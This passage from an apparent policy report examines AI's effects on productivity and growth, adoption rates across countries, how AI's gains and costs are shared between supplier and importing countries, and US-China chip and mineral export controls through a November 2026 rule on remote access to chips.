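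In a later report, Anthropic (2026) recalculated the figure under less generous assumptions. It adjusted for tasks at which Claude fails and for bottlenecks, the slow parts of a job that limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. Suppose a teacher spends half the week preparing lessons and half in the classroom, and AI makes preparation five times as fast. If every lesson still needs both, the teacher can give 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/5), or 1.67, times as many lessons. Even if preparation took no time, the teacher could give only twice as many.

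| Assumption | Extra growth in US labour productivity (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for failed tasks | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Adjusted for bottlenecks | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Adjusted for both | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Workers shift to the tasks that AI speeds up most | 2.2 to 2.6 |

The estimate adjusted for both problems, 0.6 to 0.8 points, seems the most realistic for the models of 2025. Converted to total factor productivity, even its lower end is more than five times Acemoglu's 2024 figure. The estimate does not separately discount unprofitable uses, on the reasoning that people who already use Claude must find it worthwhile. That is reasonable for someone with a cheap subscription, but less so for a company that would have to rebuild its billing system before it could use AI.

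Several inputs have changed since 2024, mostly in ways that imply larger gains. By January 2026, Anthropic had seen people use Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of occupations, up from 36 percent in earlier data. Business customers' software succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. These data all predate Claude Opus 4.5, and developers have since released much stronger models. Acemoglu's forecast now looks too low, because it assumes AI will stay poor at difficult work. But a better model raises a country's productivity only after firms use it.

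### When AI also does research

The task formula describes a one-time rise in output, spread over the years in which firms adopt AI. Once they have all adopted it, growth returns to its old rate unless the technology keeps improving. If AI also does research, growth could stay high or even accelerate, because discoveries raise productivity and a more productive economy can afford to run more AI systems that do research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017).

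A simple model of growth is g = kR / A^β, where A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, R is research effort and k is a constant. β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises. If AI does the research instead, and better technology makes that research cheaper so that R is proportional to A^γ, then growth is proportional to A^(γ − β). It accelerates if γ is greater than β.

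For example, let β be 0.5 and growth start at 1 percent a year. By the time technology has doubled, growth will have fallen to 0.7 percent if research effort is fixed. If γ is 1, growth will have risen to 1.4 percent. Nobody has measured γ for an economy in which AI does most research, so the model shows under what conditions growth would accelerate but can't predict whether it will.

Bottlenecks are the main reason to doubt it. If AI made 80 percent of the work of developing a drug 100 times faster, but tests on patients, the other 20 percent, took as long as before, the whole process would be 4.8 times as fast. No improvement in AI could make it more than five times as fast. In the model, γ would fall towards zero as the slow steps came to dominate. Aghion and his colleagues concluded that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

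AI could, however, shrink the slow share by picking better drug candidates, so that fewer trials fail, or by helping a company run more trials at once. Bottlenecks also matter much less in fields such as mathematics and software, where researchers need few physical experiments, than in medicine or construction. Economic growth would therefore probably accelerate later than progress in AI itself, where the same feedback is known as recursive self-improvement. Ding told EIG in 2024 that he still expected AI to take decades to spread, because people would have to supervise the systems and reorganise their work around them.

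Faster research in one country also benefits others. If a rival can read the paper or copy the product within a year, the discovery makes both countries richer and changes their relative positions only briefly.

### How growth changes relative power

If two economies start out equal and grow at annual rates a and b, the first is ((1 + a) / (1 + b))^T times the size of the second after T years. With growth of 3 and 2 percent, the faster one is about 10 percent larger after ten years. With growth of 5 and 2 percent, it is about 34 percent larger after ten years and 79 percent larger after twenty.

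A slower-growing state can make up for a 10 percent gap in output by spending a slightly larger share of its output on its armed forces. If both states spend 5 percent, the slower one can match its rival's budget by spending 5.5 percent. With a 34 percent gap, it would have to spend 6.7 percent, and almost 9 percent after twenty years as the gap widened.

The effect of AI use on the balance of power between two countries depends on how much more one gains from it than the other. Suppose both would grow 2 percent a year without AI, and AI adds 1.8 points a year to one country's growth, as Anthropic originally estimated. After ten years, the gap between them is 19 percent if the other country gains nothing and 9 percent if it gains half as much. On Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, AI use would hardly affect the balance of power, because even a country that got the full productivity gain while its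 rival got none would be less than 1 percent more productive after a decade.

China's output is about 65 percent of America's at market exchange rates. If China grew at 3 percent a year and America at 2 percent, China would catch up in 44 years. If China grew at 5 percent instead, it would catch up in about 15. A modest difference in how well the two countries use AI could therefore change the date of a power transition by decades.

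### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison of countries, estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. In the second quarter of 2026, the world figure was 18.8 percent, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United States ranked 21st at 33.0 percent. Ireland, France and Norway were close to 50 percent, while Japan was at 24.7 percent. *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026) reported that South Korea rose 3.5 points in a single quarter to 40.6 percent, which put it 12th.

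The United Arab Emirates and Singapore lead the ranking, although neither is among the main developers of frontier models. Singapore's share was 64.3 percent. For the Emirates, the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports 73.3 percent and 凤凰网 reports 70.1 percent. The higher figure is probably right, because 70.1 percent is also the first-quarter figure in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). CFR attributes both countries' lead to heavy investment in fast internet and digital training.

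Poorer countries are falling further behind in AI use. The average rate of use was 28.8 percent in the Global North, Microsoft's group of mostly rich countries, and 16.2 percent in the Global South. Thailand, for example, reached 13.4 percent. If these differences last and people use AI productively, AI will widen the income gap between rich and poor countries.

Microsoft estimates AI adoption largely from anonymised records of activity on more than a billion Windows devices. It then adjusts the estimates for other devices and differences in internet access. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) acknowledges that the measure is imperfect. The adjustment matters most in countries where people mainly use AI on their phones. The measure also gives the same weight to someone who asks for a recipe as to a programmer who runs AI agents all day, although the programmer adds far more to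 national output.

Surveys of firms measure economic use more directly, and most find that it is still limited. In late 2025, the European Central Bank surveyed more than 5,000 firms in the euro area. CFR reports that 27 percent did not use AI, 33 percent used it infrequently, 31 percent moderately and 7 percent significantly. Larger firms used it more. The most common obstacle was a lack of AI skills, which fits Ding's view that training determines how fast a technology spreads.

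At Princeton in 2026, the economist Nick Bloom presented a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 78 percent of firms used some form of AI, but 91 percent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives thought AI had added 0.24 percent to sales over that period and expected it to add 2.25 percent over the next three years, although 39 percent still expected no effect on productivity. These forecasts deserve some trust because the same executives' sales forecasts have usually been close to the actual results, but the effect of a new technology is harder to forecast than next year's sales.

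### Is the United States or China spreading AI faster?

Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that, by Microsoft's measure, 26.3 percent of working-age people in the United States used AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 15.4 percent in China. Because China's population is much larger, it still had roughly 150 million working-age users, while the United States had fewer than 60 million.

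Chinese figures for the same period are much higher. The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body that surveys internet users, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025. That was 36.5 percent of the population and about twice as many users as six months earlier. The two sources count different age groups, but that can't explain the whole difference. Microsoft may be missing many people who use Chinese apps on their phones, and the Chinese survey probably includes people who have tried AI only a few times. Which country ranks higher depends on which source is more accurate.

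How a country uses AI matters more for its growth than how many people use it. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that China is ahead of the United States in bringing AI into manufacturing, robotics and commerce, although it is behind on large language models. China's large share of new industrial robots partly supports this claim, but many robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI.

The two countries also differ in the kinds of work AI could speed up. Anthropic estimates that most of the American gain comes from software, management, marketing and customer service. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's economy and about a tenth of America's. AI that works on documents and code should therefore help the United States more, while AI that can run machines should help China more. If language models keep improving faster than robots, the United States will benefit first.

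Ding expects American institutions to spread AI faster than China's. He told EIG that China has tried to introduce an AI major across its university system, whereas American universities can decide for themselves whether to teach AI separately or within computer science. He also thought that China's rules on political content placed a heavy burden on the developers of its language models. Those rules probably matter more for a public chatbot than for a system that checks welds. CFR points out that American companies can also dismiss or reassign workers more easily than companies in most countries. This helps them reorganise around AI, but large layoffs could provoke a political backlash that slows adoption.

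The United States has probably gained more output per worker from AI so far, because Americans use it heavily in well-paid office work. China may well be adding users faster and appears to be ahead in using AI in factories. Nobody has asked comparable firms in both countries the same questions, so the evidence doesn't support a confident claim about which country is spreading AI faster.

### What the official figures show

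As of late 2026, AI has had no clear effect on official US productivity figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate equals the average since 1947 and is at the low end of the range for the past two years. Total output grew quickly, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent.

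The case that AI was already raising productivity had looked stronger at the start of the year. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the ten-year average. He pointed to a revision that cut the year's job growth from 584,000 to 181,000, as Fortune (2026) reported. Output had still grown strongly, so with fewer workers than first counted, each must have produced more than first thought.

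The revision explains only a small part of Brynjolfsson's estimate. The United States has about 159 million jobs on company and government payrolls, so removing 403,000 from the count raises measured productivity by about a quarter of a percentage point. The rest depends on how fast output grew and why. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* cautions that spending on AI infrastructure may have caused the growth in output, and notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

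Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, was also sceptical in March. CFR quotes him as saying that productivity had begun to rise four or five years earlier, before generative AI could have been the cause. He suggested that companies had learned to manage with fewer workers during the labour shortages of the pandemic. He added that periods of high productivity growth are rare and that later revisions to the data often remove them.

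Brynjolfsson calls his explanation for the delay the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a new technology first has to retrain its staff and redesign its work. If 5 of its 100 employees spend a year on this, the company's measured output falls by about 5 percent, even though those employees are creating something valuable. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, then rises once the new methods start to increase output. The theory is plausible, and computers and electricity had similar delays. But weak productivity figures can't confirm it, because a technology with little effect would produce them too.

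Time saved with AI doesn't automatically become extra output. An Economist article that ran in The Nightly, *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, points out that workers may use the time to relax or do less valuable work. They may also have to correct poor material that colleagues produced with AI. Imas observes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that most of the evidence for gains so far comes from studies of particular tasks and workplaces. He also thinks it is too early for AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own, to have affected the national figures. China's statistics office publishes output per worker only once a year, so an early effect would be even harder to detect there.

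### Growth from building data centres

Companies add to a country's output when they build data centres, whether or not anyone uses AI productively afterwards. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4 percent of the economy. AI was the main reason this investment boomed.

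The 92 percent overstates how much growth depended on AI. The category includes equipment and software unrelated to AI, and Furman's figure doesn't subtract imports. Suppose data-centre spending rises by $300 billion in a $30 trillion economy, and $200 billion of that goes to imported chips and servers. Spending rises by 1 percent of output, but domestic production rises by only a third of 1 percent. Without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would also have been lower, as Furman noted, and other industries would have invested more.

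No single estimate of data centres' share of growth in 2026 is reliable, because the figure depends on how economists treat imports and the investment that AI displaced. The build-out is still important. According to Axios, it helped raise the government's estimate of third-quarter growth.

Building data centres is a weaker source of long-term growth for a country than using AI. Spending on data centres adds to growth only while it is rising, and the chips inside them become outdated within years. Wider use of AI would raise productivity in industries that buy the technology, such as banking and retail, as well as in those that supply it. In February 2026, however, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found no sign of such gains in the profit margins or earnings forecasts of large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

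## How profits and dependence are spread among other countries

Most countries buy AI from abroad, so they pay part of what they gain from it to foreign suppliers of models, cloud services and chips. *AI-as-a-Service* (Quach and Huang, 2026), a study for a body that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, cites an estimate that the United States, China and Western Europe produce 62 percent of the world's AI output. Countries that import more AI than they export may get up to 78 percent of the AI they use from abroad.

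### How the gain is divided

Suppose a Brazilian accounting firm pays local staff $100,000 a year for bookkeeping, and a foreign company offers an AI agent that does the same work for $50,000. A local reseller keeps 20 percent of that price, and the rest goes abroad. A competitor then releases a similar model, and the price falls to $12,500.

| | Price of $50,000 | Price of $12,500 |
|---|---|---|
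| Firm's saving | $50,000 | $87,500 |
| Paid abroad | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Change in Brazil's income if the staff find equally paid work | +$60,000 | +$90,000 |
| Change in Brazil's income if they find no work | −$40,000 | −$10,000 |

The firm gains in every case, but Brazil gains only if the former bookkeepers' new work is worth more than the payment abroad. Competition between AI suppliers makes that condition much easier to meet.

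In *Burning the Bridge*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models an economy in which wages are already as low as workers will accept, so people who lose their jobs to AI may stay out of work. An exporter that uses AI to cut its costs can sell more abroad and earn the foreign currency to pay for the AI, but local services, such as accounting firms, sell only at home. When the model starts from Brazil's accounts, more AI in local services lowers value added at constant prices if foreign suppliers capture more than about 15 percent of the saving, even if the AI costs almost nothing to run. For exporters, the threshold is about 66 percent.

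If the agent in the example costs almost nothing to run, its supplier captures half of the saving at the higher price and an eighth at the lower one. The lower price would put the firm just under the 15 percent threshold, at which customers buy enough extra services to offset the payments abroad. Nobody has measured the share suppliers actually capture, and the Brazilian data predate generative AI, so the difference between exporters and local services is more informative than either threshold.

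Competition has so far favoured buyers. According to Quach and Huang, the price of AI output at a given level of quality has fallen by more than 90 percent. A country's total bill can still rise. If the price falls by 90 percent and use grows twentyfold, spending doubles. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, so customers are buying much more. A firm that uses a free model still pays for computing power, often in a foreign company's cloud.

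Governments also struggle to tax these profits. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out that a British customer of OpenAI signs its contract with the company's Irish subsidiary or its American parent, so Britain doesn't collect corporate tax on the profit. But profits will stay high only if the market stays concentrated, and cheap rivals could compete them away.

### What countries pay now

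Official trade statistics don't show AI payments separately, so Quach and Huang estimated them by multiplying OpenAI's revenue by each country's share of visits to ChatGPT. They estimate that Japan, South Korea and ten Southeast Asian countries together pay OpenAI between $2.5 billion a year, counting only consumer subscriptions, and $4.1 billion, counting all revenue. The higher figure is about 0.7 percent of the digital services these countries import, but for the Philippines the share could be 4 percent. The method assumes that a Filipino user is as likely to pay as a Japanese one, so it probably overstates what poorer countries spend on OpenAI. It also excludes payments to other AI companies.

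The insurer Allianz expects annual payments from eurozone users to American AI providers to rise from €2.7 billion to €34 billion if adoption is high, according to Digital Watch's *Study says AI is rewiring global trade and reshaping economic power*. That would be only about 0.2 percent of the eurozone's output, so if AI raised output by 1 or 2 percent, the eurozone would keep most of the gain. The payments would become a much bigger problem if AI agents took over a large share of office work and a few suppliers could set the price.

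The United States doesn't keep all the money other countries pay it for AI. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, found that AI-related products made up 23 percent of American imports in 2025. Taiwan and Mexico account for about half of America's trade in these products. Some of what a German company pays an American cloud provider therefore ends up with Taiwanese chipmakers.

### Cheap labour and scarce expertise

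Many poor countries have grown by making goods or providing services for foreigners at low wages. Suppose a product takes 10 hours of work, and an hour costs $20 in a rich country and $3 in a poor one. Making it in the poor country saves $170. If robots cut the work to one hour in both places, the saving falls to $17, which may not cover shipping. In an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) warn that manufacturing and services could return to rich countries in this way, undermining export-led growth.

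Office services are probably at risk sooner than factories, because language models can already do much of the work. In the Philippines, outsourcing companies employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, roughly 20 percent more than in 2022. But Quach and Huang report that by 2024 new job postings had fallen to less than half their 2022 peak. The industry has also cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. Some of the fall in postings may reflect the end of a post-pandemic hiring boom, but the lower target suggests that the industry expects weaker growth.

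India could lose income because, as The Pioneer's opinion column *AI's hidden cost for India* argues, it will import more AI services while foreign clients pay less for its own service exports. Some poor countries are also exposed through their migrants' wages. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) calculates that Tajikistan, where few jobs are directly exposed to AI, is about as exposed as a country at the 75th percentile when money sent home by workers abroad is counted.

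Poor countries could gain more than rich ones from AI as a cheap substitute for expert advice, because they have few doctors, teachers and agricultural advisers. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in rich ones. It could make workers more productive in 16.2 percent of jobs in the poorer group, close to the 18.7 percent in rich countries.

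Some early results are impressive. In Ghana, pupils used an AI maths tutor called Rori by text message for two half-hour sessions a week. After eight months they had gained nearly an extra year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. But AI advice is less useful to people who lack the money or skill to act on it. In Kenya, an AI assistant that advised small businesses over WhatsApp helped only those already doing well, partly because their owners were better at choosing which advice to follow.

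Job losses from AI may also come before its benefits. A joint study by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization found that workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, while those whom AI could help often lack reliable internet access. A call-centre worker in Manila could therefore lose work to AI years before a village nurse can use it.

### Will poor countries fall further behind?

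Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, estimated how much AI would raise output in different regions over ten years. They started from a rise in total factor productivity in a benchmark country, ΔA<sub>b</sub>, and scaled it for each region i:

ΔA<sub>i</sub> = ΔA<sub>b</sub> × (P<sub>i</sub>E<sub>i</sub> / P<sub>b</sub>E<sub>b</sub>) × access<sub>i</sub>

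P is preparedness, an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. E is exposure, the share of workers in occupations that AI can strongly affect. Access is 1 if a region can get all the AI technology it needs.

The United States scores 0.77 on preparedness and low-income countries score 0.35. In services and other industries that mostly sell at home, exposure is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries. The productivity gain in these industries in low-income countries is therefore (0.35 × 0.47) / (0.77 × 0.67), or about a third of the American gain. Cerutti and colleagues then put these gains into a model of the world economy that includes trade and investment. They assume that AI raises American productivity over the decade by 4.3 percent in the high case and 1.5 percent in the low case.

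| Region | Output gain after ten years, high case (%) | Low case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| China | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Emerging economies in Asia | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Low-income countries | 2.7 | 0.9 |

In the high case, low-income countries lose about 2.6 percent relative to the United States over the decade, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year. A poor country that would otherwise grow 2 points faster than America would still catch up, but more slowly. The gap widens if poorer countries have less access to the technology. When Cerutti and colleagues halved access for low-income countries and for emerging economies other than China, the American gain was more than three times that of low-income countries.

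The formula has no term for what a country pays for AI, so it probably overstates importers' gains. It also measures exposure by people's occupations, which may understate China's gains if AI makes factory robots much more useful. The paper dates from April 2025, before AI agents could do long tasks reliably. Larger productivity gains would widen the gap proportionally, unless agents made up for poor countries' shortage of skilled workers.

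Other economists also expect rich countries to gain more at first. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements, reached this conclusion from data on 16 industries in 56 economies. They too use a measure of AI preparedness, so their result isn't fully independent of the IMF's. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) finds that the divergence is temporary but could last a long time. In its model, advanced economies adopt AI earlier than poorer ones, which meanwhile face higher costs of capital.

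AI is reaching poorer countries faster than earlier technologies did, but few people in the poorest ones use it. According to the UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence*, AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70 percent of them live in developing countries. But those countries have more than 80 percent of the world's people, and in many of the poorest only about 5 percent use AI. The World Bank points out that poorer countries adopted steam engines about 80 years after rich ones and computers about 20 years after. ChatGPT took six months to get half of its traffic from middle-income countries. In April 2025, however, nearly 25 percent of internet users in rich countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income ones.

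### Routes for other states

Späth argues that only the United States and China can realistically control every part of AI production, so other states can only choose whom they depend on and on what terms. These states have several ways to improve those terms, and many use more than one.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea earn money whichever AI company wins, and their customers can't easily replace them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC earns about 73 percent of contract chipmakers' revenue worldwide. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are two of the three suppliers of the fast memory that AI chips need, although competition from the third, the American company Micron, limits Korea's leverage.

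In return, they depend on those customers to keep spending. AI-related goods make up 74 percent of Taiwan's exports and 32 percent of South Korea's, but only 15 percent of America's, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. If world demand for these goods fell by 30 percent, Taiwan would lose about 22 percent of its exports and the United States less than 5 percent.

**Hosting data centres.** Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates offer cheap land, plentiful energy and state money. Saudi Arabia has announced a $100 billion AI programme, according to CFR. A host has some leverage once a data centre is running, because the owner can't move the building. Before that, the owner can choose another country, and Brazil, India, Malaysia and Thailand also attract large investments. The host also needs American companies to keep supplying replacement chips, and the US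 government to keep allowing their export. Quach and Huang write that foreign owners usually retain control of the technology, so the host may learn little unless the project includes local engineering and research. The Gulf states are also vulnerable to regional conflict. During the war with Iran in 2026, Iranian attempts to block ships from the Strait of Hormuz disrupted trade.

**Adopting early.** Singapore has concentrated on using AI well and has spent little on foreign AI services. Quach and Huang estimate that it pays OpenAI at most $135 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of its imports of digital services. Adopting AI early makes Singapore richer but gives it hardly any power to coerce other countries. It also leaves Singapore dependent on American companies, which receive most of its chatbot traffic. This dependence grows as adoption deepens, because a bank that has built its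 procedures around one model can't switch in minutes the way an individual can.

**Pooling investment.** The European Union is putting billions of euros into shared computing centres called AI gigafactories, at sites from Estonia to Spain (Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles et al., *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026*, 2026). Its main leverage is the size of its market, because American and Chinese companies will accept many European rules to sell there. But Europe has less than 10 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, against 60 in the United States, and American cloud companies control 35 percent of Europe's computing capacity, according to Digital Watch. Public computing centres would reduce this dependence, though they would still need foreign chips. CFR notes that Danish businesses are eight times as likely as Romanian ones to use AI, so a new computing centre may help Denmark sooner.

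**Building national models.** India supports domestic developers such as Sarvam AI, and France has Mistral, one of Europe's few developers of advanced models. A national model can work better in local languages and keep sensitive data in the country. It can also improve a country's bargaining position even if few firms use it. In the accounting example, a domestic model that did the same work for $30,000 would stop the foreign supplier from charging $50,000.

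Keeping the model good enough to be a credible alternative is difficult. Quach and Huang cite an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has been rising by a factor of 2 to 3.1 a year. At 2.5 times a year, a model that costs $100 million today would need a successor costing about $1.6 billion in three years. India also has very little data-centre capacity, and its electricity grid needs heavy investment. Both India and France would still depend on foreign chips.

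Skilled workers are another alternative to foreign AI. Levy Yeyati argues that if local firms stop doing a task themselves, the skills fade and returning to human work becomes more expensive, so the foreign supplier can charge more when the contract is renewed. A government that can't afford a frontier model may therefore gain bargaining power by keeping some accountants and programmers in practice.

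## Control of chips and minerals as leverage over other states

The United States and China each control inputs that the other needs, and both have used them to apply pressure. Washington has withheld its best chips from China since 2022, and China has responded by restricting minerals.

### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains this kind of pressure. International business networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where others already have. A bank joins the payment system that other banks use, and a chip designer sends its orders to the factory with the most experience. Companies build these networks to make money, but a government with authority over a hub can use it against other states.

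A government with power over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut a rival out. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect, after an eighteenth-century prison design that let a guard see every cell, and the second the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, has been used for both. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials searched its records for terrorist financing. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made it disconnect Iranian banks.

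In Farrell and Newman's account, a government also needs legal authority over the companies that run the hub, and agencies capable of using it. Even then, the pressure works only if the target cannot readily find a substitute. The government must also accept that its own companies will lose sales and that every threat gives foreign customers a reason to look for another supplier.

Mineral embargoes can stop factories within weeks, while chip embargoes take years to have their full effect. A carmaker, for example, uses up magnets every day. If it has one month's stock and a new supplier needs two years to start production, it faces 23 months without magnets. An AI chip keeps working for years after delivery, so a country that can't buy new ones can still use its old data centres and falls behind only as its rivals build more.

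### From minerals to data centres

No country controls the whole supply chain of an AI chip.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Refiners purify gallium, germanium and rare earths | China |
| Lithography | Machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light | ASML (Netherlands), with key parts from the United States and Germany |
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software | Nvidia and other American companies |
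| Fabrication | Factories build the circuits layer by layer | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| Memory | Manufacturers stack fast memory chips | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Packaging | Factories join processor and memory into one unit | Mostly TSMC |
| Data centre | Operators connect thousands of chips and rent them out | Mostly American cloud companies |

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, and China as dominant in critical raw materials. China's minerals matter more for the equipment around the processor than for the processor itself, which contains little of them. Precision motors in chip factories, for example, use rare-earth magnets.

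The United States makes few of the most advanced chips itself, so it relies on export law to control who gets them. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American design software or equipment. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington claims the right to require licences for goods made abroad with such technology. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can therefore need an American licence. TSMC complies because it couldn't run its factories for long without American suppliers. The world's reliance on TSMC also means that other countries have more to lose from any conflict over Taiwan.

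Lithography is the hardest step for China to replace. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, and each pass can spoil some chips. If each pass ruined 2 percent of them, 20 extra passes would leave 67 percent of the original yield. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet produced working chips.

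### American controls before November 2026

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The chip limits depended on how fast a chip calculated and exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia continued selling to China by offering versions with slower data exchange, the A800 and H800.

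A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) concluded that they now covered both Nvidia chips, and interpreted the change as a warning to other companies not to design chips around the rules. The bureau had dropped the data exchange test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. Nvidia nevertheless designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400.

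The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended US export controls to fast memory and to more equipment made outside the United States. In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies, and to export the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

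President Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly. His administration stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covered a much stronger chip, the H200, which has the same total processing performance as the H100. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse such applications, but would now consider each on its merits. A supplier could ship to China no more than half the total computing power it sold in the United States. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called the change "a notable recalibration", since the H200 was only just below the frontier of American chips.

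Throughout these changes, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they couldn't buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. A company in Shanghai could therefore train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

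### The rule of November 2026

Public attention turned to this gap because of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that began within a Chinese games business. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that American officials had been investigating since 2024 whether the company was smuggling Nvidia chips into China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that it was also suspected of selling Chinese customers remote access. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 12 November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of spying for China.

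Four days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a new rule on remote access. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text. Companies had expected such a rule for some time, so the scandal probably affected its timing and authorship more than its basic aim. Nvidia's board brought Huang back on 23 November. Hours later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to buy American technology.

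The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and has three main parts.

**Remote access.** The rule controls chip shipments rather than rental contracts. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. That threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s, each with a TPP of about 15,800. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that several data centres count as one if their operators network them to work as a whole. Changing a data centre's use to serve Chinese customers after the chips arrive also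 requires a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

The rule doesn't ban remote access outright, because BIS decides each application on its merits. It also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Small rentals remain legal. A Chinese developer could perhaps rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies, but they would be much better for running finished models than for training a large one, which needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly.

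Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), whoever the final customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments, which it must do monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. This should move business to American operators and strengthen both of Farrell and Newman's effects, because Washington can reach those operators' records and services more easily.

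Host countries have little say in US rules on AI chip exports. Garekar (2026) warned in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data-centre boom. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their ties to the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Governments that tolerate such evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

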